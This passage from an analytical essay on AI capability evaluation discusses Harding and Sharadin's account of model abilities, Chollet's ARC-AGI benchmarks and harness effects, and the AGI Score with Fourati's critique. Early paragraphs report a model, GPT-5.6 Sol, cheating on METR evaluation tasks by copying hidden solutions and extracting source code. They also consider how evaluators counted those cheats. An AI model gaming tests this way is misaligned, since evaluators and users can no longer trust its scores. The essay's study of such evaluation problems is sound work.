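In all these episodes, evaluators distinguish what a model did on a test from what it can do. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, illustrate the difference with an imagined man, Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If he can, he still has the ability when bad light causes him to make mistakes. He might also sort every vase correctly without having the ability, either because he has seen these vases before and memorised their labels, or because he is only separating out the worn ones and the forgeries happen to be worn.

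An ability therefore looks like a disposition. A lump of sugar is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water, because it would dissolve if someone did. Philosophers have long proposed a similar "conditional analysis" of abilities, on which a person can do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt this to AI models roughly as follows:

> A model can do *X* if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at *X* whenever it tries to do *X*.

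The background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the software around the model. They can change a score greatly, as the persona prompt did in the imitation game, without giving the model a new ability. Harding and Sharadin conclude that a fair comparison should test each model under the conditions that suit it best, even if these differ between models. The requirement that the model be trying excludes conditions that make the task trivial, such as a prompt that contains the answer.

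How reliably a model must succeed depends on the capability. METR uses a success rate of 50%, but a developer who wants to know whether a model can produce hate speech may worry about a single success. So the analysis still needs something like the threshold *t*, which people choose to suit their purpose.

Harding and Sharadin also argue that benchmarks "cannot feature as part of a definition" of an ability, because most abilities have no benchmark, including many ordinary ones such as organising a particular person's calendar. This works against a definition that names an existing benchmark, but it doesn't exclude one based on how a model *would* score on a benchmark that somebody could build. That kind of definition is already close to the conditional analysis.

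### What "trying" means for a model

Harding and Sharadin count a language model as trying to do *X* if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing *X*. They do not assume that the model has a will or intentions. They suggest testing this by altering the question. The output should change if the alteration matters to *X* and stay the same if it doesn't.

Suppose a user asks a model for 23 + 34, and it answers 57. If the model is adding, its answer should change when the user replaces 23 with 24, but not when the user writes "plus" instead of "+". If the prompt had begun by telling the model to answer 57 to every question, the model would still answer 57 after the change to 24, so it would be following that instruction rather than adding.

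The same test works for memorised answers. If a model has memorised the fix to a bug, evaluators can alter the bug so that the old fix no longer works. The test is harder to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol. If METR changed a task and updated the hidden solution to match, a model that copied the solution would change its output just as an honest solver would. To tell the two apart, METR would have to change the task but leave the old solution in the hidden file. Harding and Sharadin recognise that the alterations must separate *X* from whatever else the model may be doing, but evaluators can design such alterations only for shortcuts they have thought of.

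Harding and Sharadin recommend that evaluators discard outputs in which the model was not trying and measure how often it succeeds in the rest. METR used a similar procedure to get its figure of 71 hours, which illustrates the method's weakness. Harding and Sharadin warn that the result becomes less trustworthy as fewer attempts remain. A model may also cheat mostly on tasks it could not have solved honestly, in which case discarding those attempts makes it look better than it is.

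The analysis has a problem with models that can never try. Developers might train a model so thoroughly that no prompt could get it to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but we would probably say the training had removed the ability. The same problem arises with human abilities, and some philosophers answer it by requiring that the person be in a position to try something that would lead to success. Harding and Sharadin think they could add such a requirement and measure how available an action is to a model by how likely the model is to produce text that carries it out.

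These difficulties concern the details of the analysis, and even a rough version explains how scores can be too low or too high. A model that would solve a problem if it tried may still fail because the test requires a name that the problem doesn't state, and a model that copies the answer may pass without trying to solve the problem.

### The operationalist's reply

An operationalist, who identifies a concept with the procedure that measures it, can accept that these events happened and still deny step 4 of the argument. On this view, the old FrontierMath scores were correct values of one quantity, which Epoch then replaced with another, measured by a better specified procedure. Epoch therefore did not discover that the old scores were wrong. METR's three numbers are also compatible with this view, because each rule for counting cheats defines a different quantity, and METR reported all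 three.

The reply is partly right about METR. Someone who fears that AI models will break into computer systems may want to count extracting hidden source code as a success. No fact about GPT-5.6 Sol determines whether "time horizon" should refer to skill at this or at honest programming. But once METR has decided to ask about honest programming, there is a further question about whether the model could have solved the tasks on which it cheated, and none of the three rules can be used to answer it.

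Anyone who gives this reply must also explain why the new procedure is better. Greater exactness isn't enough, because the old procedures were already exact. A test that checks for a function called "get_annotation" gives the same result every time, and an answer in a key can be definite and still be wrong.

Perhaps a better procedure is one that predicts more. OpenAI complained that gains on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflected "real-world software development abilities", and an operationalist could define those abilities by further procedures, such as checking how often programmers accept a model's work. This proposal is reasonable, but one score would no longer define the capability, which would depend on how a range of results fit together, much as intelligence does for Cronbach and Meehl. The proposal also doesn't describe how the engineers found the faults. They read what the task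 asked for and considered whether a correct solution could fail, without checking which tests made the best predictions.

Physicists could also judge one thermometer better than another because their theories eventually explained the worse one's errors. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that "intelligence" does not work in AI as "mass" and "charge" do in physics, since people keep revising its meaning as new systems appear. Evaluators of coding models can manage without a theory like the physicists' because they can usually check whether a program does what somebody asked for. Evaluators of general intelligence have nothing so definite to check, so people may agree that a score is misleading and still disagree about what a corrected one should measure. The argument from correction is therefore strongest for narrow skills.

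A defender of the definition could try to avoid corrections by defining the capability as a high score on a *perfect* benchmark, with no faulty tests, leaked answers or shortcuts. But the engineers called a test faulty when someone could solve the problem and fail the test, or pass it without solving the problem. If that is what "faulty" means, we need to know what counts as solving the problem before we can say which benchmark is perfect, so the definition depends on the capability it was supposed to define.

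## ARC-AGI: a test whose makers deny that passing it proves AGI

François Chollet defined general intelligence before he designed a test for it, so he could say what a score was supposed to measure. He began *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) by explaining why he distrusted the usual measure of progress in AI, a machine's skill at a particular game or task.

### Buying skill

Developers can give a machine almost unlimited skill at a known task without making it better at anything else. Chollet calls this "buying" skill. They can build in knowledge, as the engineers of the chess computer Deep Blue did, or supply more training data. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It could also play with only 16 of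 the game's more than 100 characters.

Chollet argues that even a very simple machine could master a video game by storing a huge number of situations with a good move for each. In a new situation, it would make the move stored for the most similar one. With enough data it would play very well, but it could not adapt if the rules changed.

Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, using an ability that would have helped her learn many other things. We can't assume this about a machine that became good at chess in some other way. Chollet concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range of tasks.

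He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks they weren't told about in advance, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent.

This efficiency is always relative to a range of tasks. Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. A very fit person can run, swim and climb, but nobody is fit enough to live on Venus. In his view, human intelligence is general only in this limited sense. He therefore measures machines on tasks that people can do, and rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to rank all possible agents on a single scale.

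### Chollet's formula

Chollet's formal measure uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. Let *S* be the shortest program that does a given task well enough. The measure depends on three quantities, each expressed as a fraction of the length of *S*:

- *P*, the system's priors, is the part of *S* that its starting state already supplies.
- *E*, its experience, is the relevant new information it receives during training. At each step, we work out how much the new data could shorten the part of *S* that the system still lacks, and then we add up the results.
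- *GD*, the generalization difficulty, is the part of *S* that is still missing when we have both the system's starting state and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training.

Chollet illustrates generalization difficulty with points on a line. In training, the right answer is "false" for −0.75 and "true" for 0.15. One of the shortest programs that fit these answers says "true" for any number above zero. It fails on −0.1, for which the right answer is "true". A longer program that stores the training points and copies the answer of the nearest one would succeed. The simplest program that fits the training data may therefore do poorly on new cases.

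Slightly simplified, the formula is:

*I* = Avg [ ω × θ × Σ *p*(*C*) × *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ]

Here θ is the skill level that counts as good enough at the task, and ω is the value we place on reaching it. *C* is a possible course of training, and *p*(*C*) is its probability. The sum covers only the courses after which the system reaches θ, so a system that learns the task only half the time loses credit. Avg is the average over all tasks in the chosen range.

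Suppose that *S* is 100 bits long, that ω × θ is 1, and that three systems all learn the task every time:

| System | *P* | *E* | *GD* | *GD* / (*P* + *E*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Mostly built in | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The slow learner has to see the same examples several times, and the information in them counts again each time because the learner had not yet absorbed it. Engineers built 90 of the 100 bits into the last system, which leaves little for it to work out. All three end up equally skilled, but the quick learner is twice as intelligent as the slow one and five times as intelligent as the system with built-in knowledge.

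Chollet says that many definitions of intelligence may be valid and that he wanted a useful one, so his definition is an explication, not an analysis of the ordinary word. It sometimes departs from ordinary usage. Suppose a brain injury leaves a woman unable to form lasting memories, but she still reasons well and talks sensibly about everything she knew before. Most people would call her intelligent, though she would score very low on any task that takes more than a few minutes to learn. Chollet also admits that ω is subjective, so someone must decide how much each task matters, as with any single score for intelligence.

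### A puzzle in one row

Chollet's benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), originally had 1,000 puzzles. Each has 3.3 example pairs of grids on average, and the solver has to apply the rule behind them to a new grid. In one puzzle, a red object moves towards a blue object until they touch. A version of it with a single row of five cells might look like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
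| Example 1 | red, empty, empty, empty, blue | empty, empty, empty, red, blue |
| Example 2 | red, empty, empty, blue, empty | empty, empty, red, blue, empty |
| Test | blue, empty, empty, empty, red | ? |

After the first example, a solver might guess that red moves three cells to the right. The second example rules this out, since red moves only two. "Red moves right until it touches blue" fits both examples but fails in the test, where blue is on the left. "Red moves towards blue until they touch" also fits both examples, and gives the correct answer: blue, red, empty, empty, empty.

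People tend to see this quickly because they think of red as heading for blue. According to a theory in developmental psychology, people are born with some assumptions of this kind about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. Chollet designed the puzzles to require only this "core knowledge", so that education would not give any person or machine an advantage. He also allowed three attempts per test grid, so a solver who could not decide between the last two rules could try both.

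### What the score leaves out

A system's ARC score is the fraction of puzzles it solves. Applying Chollet's formula to even the one-row puzzle would require a full description of what the solver knew at the start and the shortest program that solves the puzzle, which no general method can find. Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that ARC did not measure the generalization difficulty of its puzzles, and that nobody had established whether a high score predicted success at anything else.

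Chollet designed ARC to hold priors and experience constant instead of measuring them. The puzzles require little knowledge and come with few examples, and he kept some of them private so that developers could not prepare for them. But a developer can still invent thousands of similar puzzles and train a system on those. Each of the three systems in the table above would get one point for solving a puzzle, even though the formula ranks them very differently.

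Chollet still suggested that a machine that solved ARC as well as people do could learn a wide range of human tasks from a handful of demonstrations. He called this "highly speculative" and said that it might fail as badly as the earlier hope that work on chess would lead to general abilities, especially if unintelligent shortcuts could solve ARC.

### Three versions

OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5% on the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, five years after Chollet published them. In March 2025 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but harder rules (ARC Prize, 2025). At least two people had solved each task, while language models without extended reasoning scored 0% and reasoning systems scored below 10%. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%. By June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached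 89.2%, according to ARC Prize's list of results.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with simple turn-based games. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes hundreds of environments, made by human designers, that give the player no instructions, rules or stated goals. The player has to experiment to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. In *ARC-AGI-3*, Henry, Wexler and colleagues (2026) call the ability these games test "agentic intelligence". ARC Prize divides it into exploring, building a model of the environment, setting goals, and making and carrying out a plan.

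People could solve every environment, but the best AI system scored 0.50% at first, according to R&D World. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. In September, a little over five months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra scored up to 99.9%.

ARC Prize's statements about AGI have been less consistent than its denials suggest. Chollet said that o3 was not AGI. While ARC-AGI-2 was the current test, ARC Prize wrote on its home page that "AGI remains unsolved", but also that the benchmark "measures general intelligence through skill acquisition efficiency". When it presented the third version, ARC Prize wrote that people could declare that AGI had arrived once they had built a system that learned as efficiently as humans do.

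### One model, two harnesses

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. Under the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's internal reasoning from one move to the next. When the record of a game became too long, the adapter compressed it so that Astra could still use its earlier work.

OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost its private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the model lost the oldest moves too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compressed the record, the model's score on the public games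 rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

The difference was larger for Astra. ARC Prize ran it at several levels of "reasoning effort", a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

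Under the Standard harness, more thinking raised the score considerably, probably because it partly made up for what Astra had forgotten. With the adapter, it made hardly any difference. Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. The adapter run that scored 99.9% also cost less, at $18,817 against $26,098 for the best run under the Standard harness.

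People who quoted these results often combined different runs. ARC Prize reported that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. R&D World traces this figure to the maximum-effort run with the adapter, which scored 98.6%, and says that it covers only the levels Astra completed. On average, Astra took 51.7% fewer actions per level. Many reports, including one by TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the older model had used the Standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

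### Which score is Astra's?

The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because every model plays under the same conditions. But the 62.7% score may understate what Astra can do. Harding and Sharadin would test each model under the conditions that suit it best, as long as those conditions do not solve the task for it. A harness that explained the rules of the games would raise the score without showing that the model could discover them. The adapter, by contrast, gave Astra only its own earlier thoughts.

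The comparison with people is another reason to prefer the adapter. Human testers could remember their thinking between moves. Under the Standard harness, Astra was more like the woman with the brain injury, playing with the help of a notebook. To find out whether Astra learns a game as efficiently as a person does, we should let it remember between moves too.

One reason not to attribute either score to the model alone is that Chollet's definition applies to a system with an internal state and a way to update it after each new piece of information. Astra's parameters do not change while it plays, so what it learns during a game survives only if the harness passes it on. Changing the harness therefore changes how the system updates itself. By Chollet's definition, ARC Prize tested two learning systems that contained the same model, and one learned much better than the other.

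TNW similarly concludes that an assembled system scored 99.9%, while OpenAI sells a model. But the adapter uses documented features that any developer who pays for OpenAI's models can turn on, so customers can use much the same system. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* objects that rival developers have no access to the adapter. That is a good reason not to rank Astra's 99.9% against rivals' scores under the Standard harness, but it doesn't affect what Astra can do.

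Rivals can also build their own harnesses. According to TNW, Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built. To interpret that result, we would need to know how much knowledge of such games Nvidia's engineers had built into the harness, because Chollet holds that a system's score may partly reflect what its developers know.

ARC Prize now publishes results for both harnesses. Its list, which runs to 20 November 2026, shows OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list doesn't show which harness each model used, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 used a provider adapter. Faisal also reports that the best entry in the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56%, and that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with open-source programs that run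 offline.

### "The AGI era"

When OpenAI launched Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) also quotes him as saying that in a couple of years people might look back and say AGI was created at about this time, perhaps with this model. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

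ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, wrote on the day of the launch that Astra was "meaningful progress towards generalization" but that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Live Science quotes him explaining that the organisation had already said, when it released ARC-AGI-3, that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games are closed and deterministic (the same action in the same situation always has the same result), while much of the world is neither. Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize with Chollet, said "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

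Brockman and Kamradt contradict each other less than the headlines suggested. Brockman was guessing how people would later date the arrival of AGI, and Business Standard notes that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials. He cited the ARC-AGI-3 score but put particular weight on Astra's ability to operate a computer, filling in forms and working through spreadsheets. Kamradt said that the score did not establish that Astra was AGI, but he did not deny that it was.

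Two Australian researchers told Information Age that the remark went too far. Toby Walsh said he was sure people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He thinks ARC-AGI-3 measures one part of general intelligence and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it. Rebecca Johnson argued that nobody could yet say whether Astra was AGI, because the term had no stable definition. Her objection applies to Brockman, but ARC Prize does have a definition, based on how efficiently a system can learn whatever humans can learn.

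### Has ARC Prize moved the goal?

Critics of AI's sceptics have long complained that people move the goal whenever a machine reaches it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who argued that people redefine "real intelligence" whenever machines acquire an ability that once seemed uniquely human. People treated chess as a stand-in for thinking until Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and then gave it much less weight.

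ARC Prize is open to this charge. It put "AGI" in the name of its test and said on its website that the test measured general intelligence. It also said that people could declare AGI when a system learned as efficiently as humans. Then Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than the median tester on nearly every level, and ARC Prize replied that the games were closed and deterministic. Nothing in its earlier statement suggested that this would matter. Systems have now passed three versions of the test, and a fourth is on the way. Case and Danger say in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that the fourth will test open-ended innovation, which many people would also find hard. Since no finite test can cover every skill that a human can acquire, ARC Prize could keep denying that it had seen AGI whatever a system did.

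In ARC Prize's defence, its tests have changed much more than its definition of intelligence. In a 2019 paper, before any machine did well on his puzzles, Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. He warned that systems might solve the puzzles by shortcuts, and wrote that all-or-nothing puzzles were too limited. A better test, he wrote, would let the solver interact with the task and would measure how much feedback it needed. ARC-AGI-3, which lets players experiment and counts their actions, is close to the test he described seven years earlier, so he can hardly have invented it to stop machines from passing.

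Chollet also answers the general complaint, using chess as an example. Chess impressed people because a human needs general intelligence to become good at it. When a program won without any, they learned that chess was a worse sign of general intelligence in machines than in people, but their idea of intelligence stayed the same. On this view, ARC Prize replaces its tests to get a better measure of the same thing, as physicists did when they replaced mercury thermometers.

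The results give this defence some support. GPT-5.6 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. The harness explains part of the gap, but even with OpenAI's preferred settings the model reached only 38.3% on the public games. So a system can do very well on both sets of puzzles and still be poor at learning new games. Anyone who had treated a high score on the puzzles as proof of human-like learning would have been wrong about GPT-5.6.

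### What a pass should count for

ARC Prize used low scores to argue that AGI had not arrived, so it can't treat high scores as irrelevant, though it can treat them as weaker evidence. Any system that could acquire every human skill as efficiently as people do would be able to learn these games, so failing them would rule a system out. A system that succeeded might still be unable to learn everything else. ARC Prize in effect accepts that any AGI would pass the test, but rejects the other half of the schema's "if and only if", that any system that passes is AGI.

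Even the half it accepts requires a carefully chosen threshold. The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with a human baseline, and OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in this estimate, and the 48% is not directly comparable with Astra's scores, which come from a different set of games. But if the estimate is roughly right, a threshold of 85% would exclude a typical human. When a model fails because the harness discarded its reasoning, the failure also shows little about how well the model learns.

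A pass is stronger evidence of AGI when fewer systems without general intelligence would also pass. Suppose we give a new system a 5% chance of being AGI before it takes the test, and that any AGI would pass. If one in ten systems that aren't AGI would also pass, a pass raises the chance to about 34%. If half of them would, because developers have had time to train for such tests, a pass raises it only to about 10%. A test can therefore become weaker evidence over the years even if its puzzles stay the same. This could happen to ARC-AGI-3 too, because it counts the actions a system takes during a game but not the practice it may have had at similar games before.

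This explains why ARC Prize keeps making new tests, but not why it told people that the old ones measured general intelligence. That slogan and the name "ARC-AGI" encouraged people to expect that a system that passed would be AGI, so the charge of moving the goal is fair against them, but much weaker against the definition.

ARC Prize also needs some way to recognise success, or nobody could ever prove it wrong under its own definition. It measures the remaining gap by looking for tasks that people find easy and machines find hard. This suggests that if many people search hard for such tasks and can no longer find any, the gap has closed as far as anyone can tell. Walsh's offer to eat his hat is a bet that people could still find such tasks for Astra. In 2019, Chollet proposed also checking how well scores on the puzzles predict usefulness at real tasks, once machines could solve the puzzles.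 Several machines now can, so researchers could test how well a score of 99.9% predicts that usefulness.

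## The AGI Score: matching a human ability profile

ARC Prize has refused to name a score that would prove a system is AGI, but *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) names one. It defines an AGI as an AI system that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", and measures this with an "AGI Score" on which 100% means AGI. In the schema, *t* is 100% and *B* is a large collection of tasks modelled on the tests psychologists give to people.

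The paper's 33 authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who helped develop the theory of human abilities behind the score. They complain that people keep changing the criteria for AGI as machines meet them, and they wanted a fixed standard.

### A map of human abilities

Their theory is called Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Its main evidence comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people do well. For example, if skill at one kind of pattern puzzle predicts skill at other kinds much better than it predicts skill at recognising rhythms, psychologists infer that pattern puzzles draw on a separate ability. CHC theory arranges such abilities in three layers, with general intelligence, or *g*, at the top, broad abilities such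 as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities, such as remembering a short list, at the bottom.

The AGI Score uses the middle layer. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), McGrew listed 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six that are mainly physical or sensory, such as touch and smell, and made ten domains from the rest. They merged general with specialised knowledge, and they split long-term memory into storing information and retrieving it. Each domain is worth up to 10 points:

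| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition problem in algebra | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around fixed dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
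| Long-term memory storage | Answer questions about a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses of a pencil for one minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after someone has rotated it | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

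OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5 in 2025, so the score rose by 30 points in about two years. Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on their website in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, which appeared that November, relies on the same scores. Developers have released much stronger models since GPT-5, so its score of 57% is a poor guide to the best systems of 2026.

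### Remembering a story for two days

GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain what one has recently learned. Four of the ten points for memory storage are for linking previously unrelated things, such as a face and a name. Three are for remembering the gist of stories, films and events, and three are for exact recall.

Most of the tests include a delay of "48 hours' worth of experiences". For example, the tester gives the system a 3,000-word story with several plot lines, lets it do other things, and then asks about the characters' motives. In another test, the system learns an arbitrary cipher and must encrypt a message with it two days later. To pass a test on a set of 10 to 20 words, the system must recall at least 90% of them, and at least 90% of the words it gives must come from the set. A user might tell the system always to use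 the Oxford comma, then check a week later whether it does so without a reminder.

The tester has to ask these questions in a new session with external tools switched off. Otherwise a language model could reread the story in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions": developers use a system's strength in one domain to make up for a weakness in another, which makes the system seem more general than it is. A programmer can paste an entire codebase into the context window of a model that cannot learn it, but this takes a lot of computation and fails when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience. Search tools can similarly hide a model's inability to recall facts reliably. Without them, GPT-5 scored 0 out of 4 for avoiding made-up answers.

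It is hard to say exactly what counts as a contortion. OpenAI's adapter for ARC-AGI-3 compressed the record of a game so that Astra could keep using its earlier work. A product that compressed each day's conversations in the same way and loaded them into the next session might pass the test with the story. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that long-term memory could be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its responses, but they do not require this. They object to context windows because they take too much computation and stop working after a while. If those are the objections, a compressed record that needed little computation and lasted for years should earn the points.

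*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out a further gap. Hendrycks and colleagues do not require a system to act on its own, but they also do not say whether performing well when prompted is enough.

### Solving the dataset and solving the task

The AGI Score specifies tasks, such as answering questions about a long document, but has no fixed set of questions, so it is not a benchmark in the usual sense. Hendrycks and colleagues use existing datasets mostly as minimum requirements. For instance, a system must get more than 85% on PIQA, a dataset about everyday physical situations, to earn the points for common sense, but that score does not prove that it has common sense. For some other tasks, a high score is sufficient, "subject to memorization and robustness checks". A system that gets more than 95% on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, earns both points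 for arithmetic if it passes those checks. Graders may also use better tests when they become available.

This protects the definition from much of what went wrong with SWE-bench Verified. A model that has seen the answers has solved the dataset but not the task, so a grader should withhold the points. A program that stores the answers to every known question is therefore not a counterexample. Block's impossible machine might still be one, since it also has replies to questions nobody has asked yet.

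But the score now depends on the grader's judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people may give the same system different scores, and they leave readers to decide whose grading is reasonable. The definition is therefore less exact than a figure like 57% suggests. To judge whether a system has really solved the task of understanding a document, the grader must also already know what that involves. This doesn't make the definition circular, because it explains general intelligence in terms of narrower abilities, and people can more easily agree that a system remembers a phone number than that it is intelligent.

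### What would a well-educated adult score?

Most well-educated adults would fall short of 100%. Four points are for induction, which Hendrycks and colleagues test with Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the solver finds the missing piece of a pattern. Only a result at or above the 90th percentile earns full marks, so someone who outscores 80% of people gets two points out of four. Three more points are for producing images and short videos, and few people can make a video such as one of a grizzly bear catching a fish. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that people do this in their heads or with tools, and they treat the task as a proxy for imagination. A deaf historian would also lose most of the ten points for auditory processing.

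They explain that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything in the tests, not just anyone with a degree. In that case, the definition's wording and the 100% score set different standards. A machine that matched a typical graduate would seem to satisfy the wording but would miss 100% by several points. The definition applies only to AI systems, so it does not imply that the graduate lacks general intelligence. Yet if she has general intelligence, it is hard to see why a machine with exactly her abilities would not.

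### Adding up the ten domains

The woman in the previous section who could no longer form lasting memories would have an AGI Score of 90% if she got full marks in every other domain. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss an AI system with the same profile and concede that the total would be misleading, since a kind of amnesia would severely limit what the system could do. They recommend publishing all ten domain scores along with the total.

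Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the total itself. By averaging the domains, Hendrycks and colleagues allow a strength in one to make up for a complete failure in another. Fourati replaces the average with a family of averages:

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the domain scores, and *p* controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. If *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of all ten scores multiplied together. If *p* is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which punishes weaknesses even more:

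| Domain scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten at 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Nine at 100, one at 10 | 91 | 79 | 53 |
| Nine at 100, one at 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| All ten at 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The geometric mean of nine scores of 100 and one of 0 is 0, because anything multiplied by 0 is 0. But all three means give 100 to the same systems, because no domain score can exceed 100 to make up for a shortfall in another. The weights don't affect which systems reach 100% either, as long as every domain counts for something. Mathematics could count for 10% or 50%, and a system would still need full marks in every domain. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore avoid the trouble that Legg and Hutter had with weights, although somebody still had to choose the ten domains.

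So Fourati and Hendrycks agree on what AGI is but disagree on how close a system is to it. Lowering the threshold to 90% would make them disagree on the definition too, because a system with no lasting memory would then pass under the arithmetic mean and fail under the geometric mean.

Fourati has a good argument about progress. Human abilities depend on one another, as reasoning does on working memory, and a severe weakness in one usually impairs the whole person. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly compare a mind to an engine held back by its worst parts, which is an odd comparison because their score adds up the separate abilities.

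Fourati's own figures are harder to interpret. He gives GPT-5 an arithmetic mean of 58%, one point above the current version of the AGI Score, and a geometric mean of 16%. The geometric mean should be 0, since GPT-5 scored 0 for memory storage, but Fourati replaces zeros with a very small number. His 16% corresponds to a replacement of one millionth, if full marks count as 1. One thousandth would have given about 31%, and a millionth of a millionth about 4%. Nothing about GPT-5 determines which replacement is right.

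Fourati also imagines a successor that differs from GPT-5 only in scoring 30% for memory storage. This change raises the arithmetic mean by three points and the geometric mean from 16% to about 55%. A model that began to remember its users might be that much better. But improving GPT-5's reasoning from 70% to 100% instead would raise the geometric mean by less than one point, which seems far too little.

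To get a single figure, Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. He thinks these figures are more realistic than 27% and 58%, partly because GPT-5 scored only 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version. The ARC-AGI-2 result is weak support, since the makers of a test can lower everyone's percentage by choosing harder puzzles. Models also improved on those puzzles very quickly. A system with full marks in nine domains and 0 in the tenth gets about 38% on Fourati's measure, so if models keep getting better at puzzles without acquiring a lasting memory, their ARC-AGI-2 scores will rise far above their scores on his measure.

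Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, separates two questions that both rules conflate. One is whether ten points for hearing represent the same amount of ability as ten points for mathematics, which converting both to percentages does not ensure. The other is whether a strength may make up for a weakness, which depends on what the system is for. A system that translates printed books does not need hearing, but a personal assistant that forgets everything overnight is of little use. No single rule for combining the scores will suit both systems, which is a good reason to look at the ten scores separately.

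### Do human tests measure the same thing in machines?

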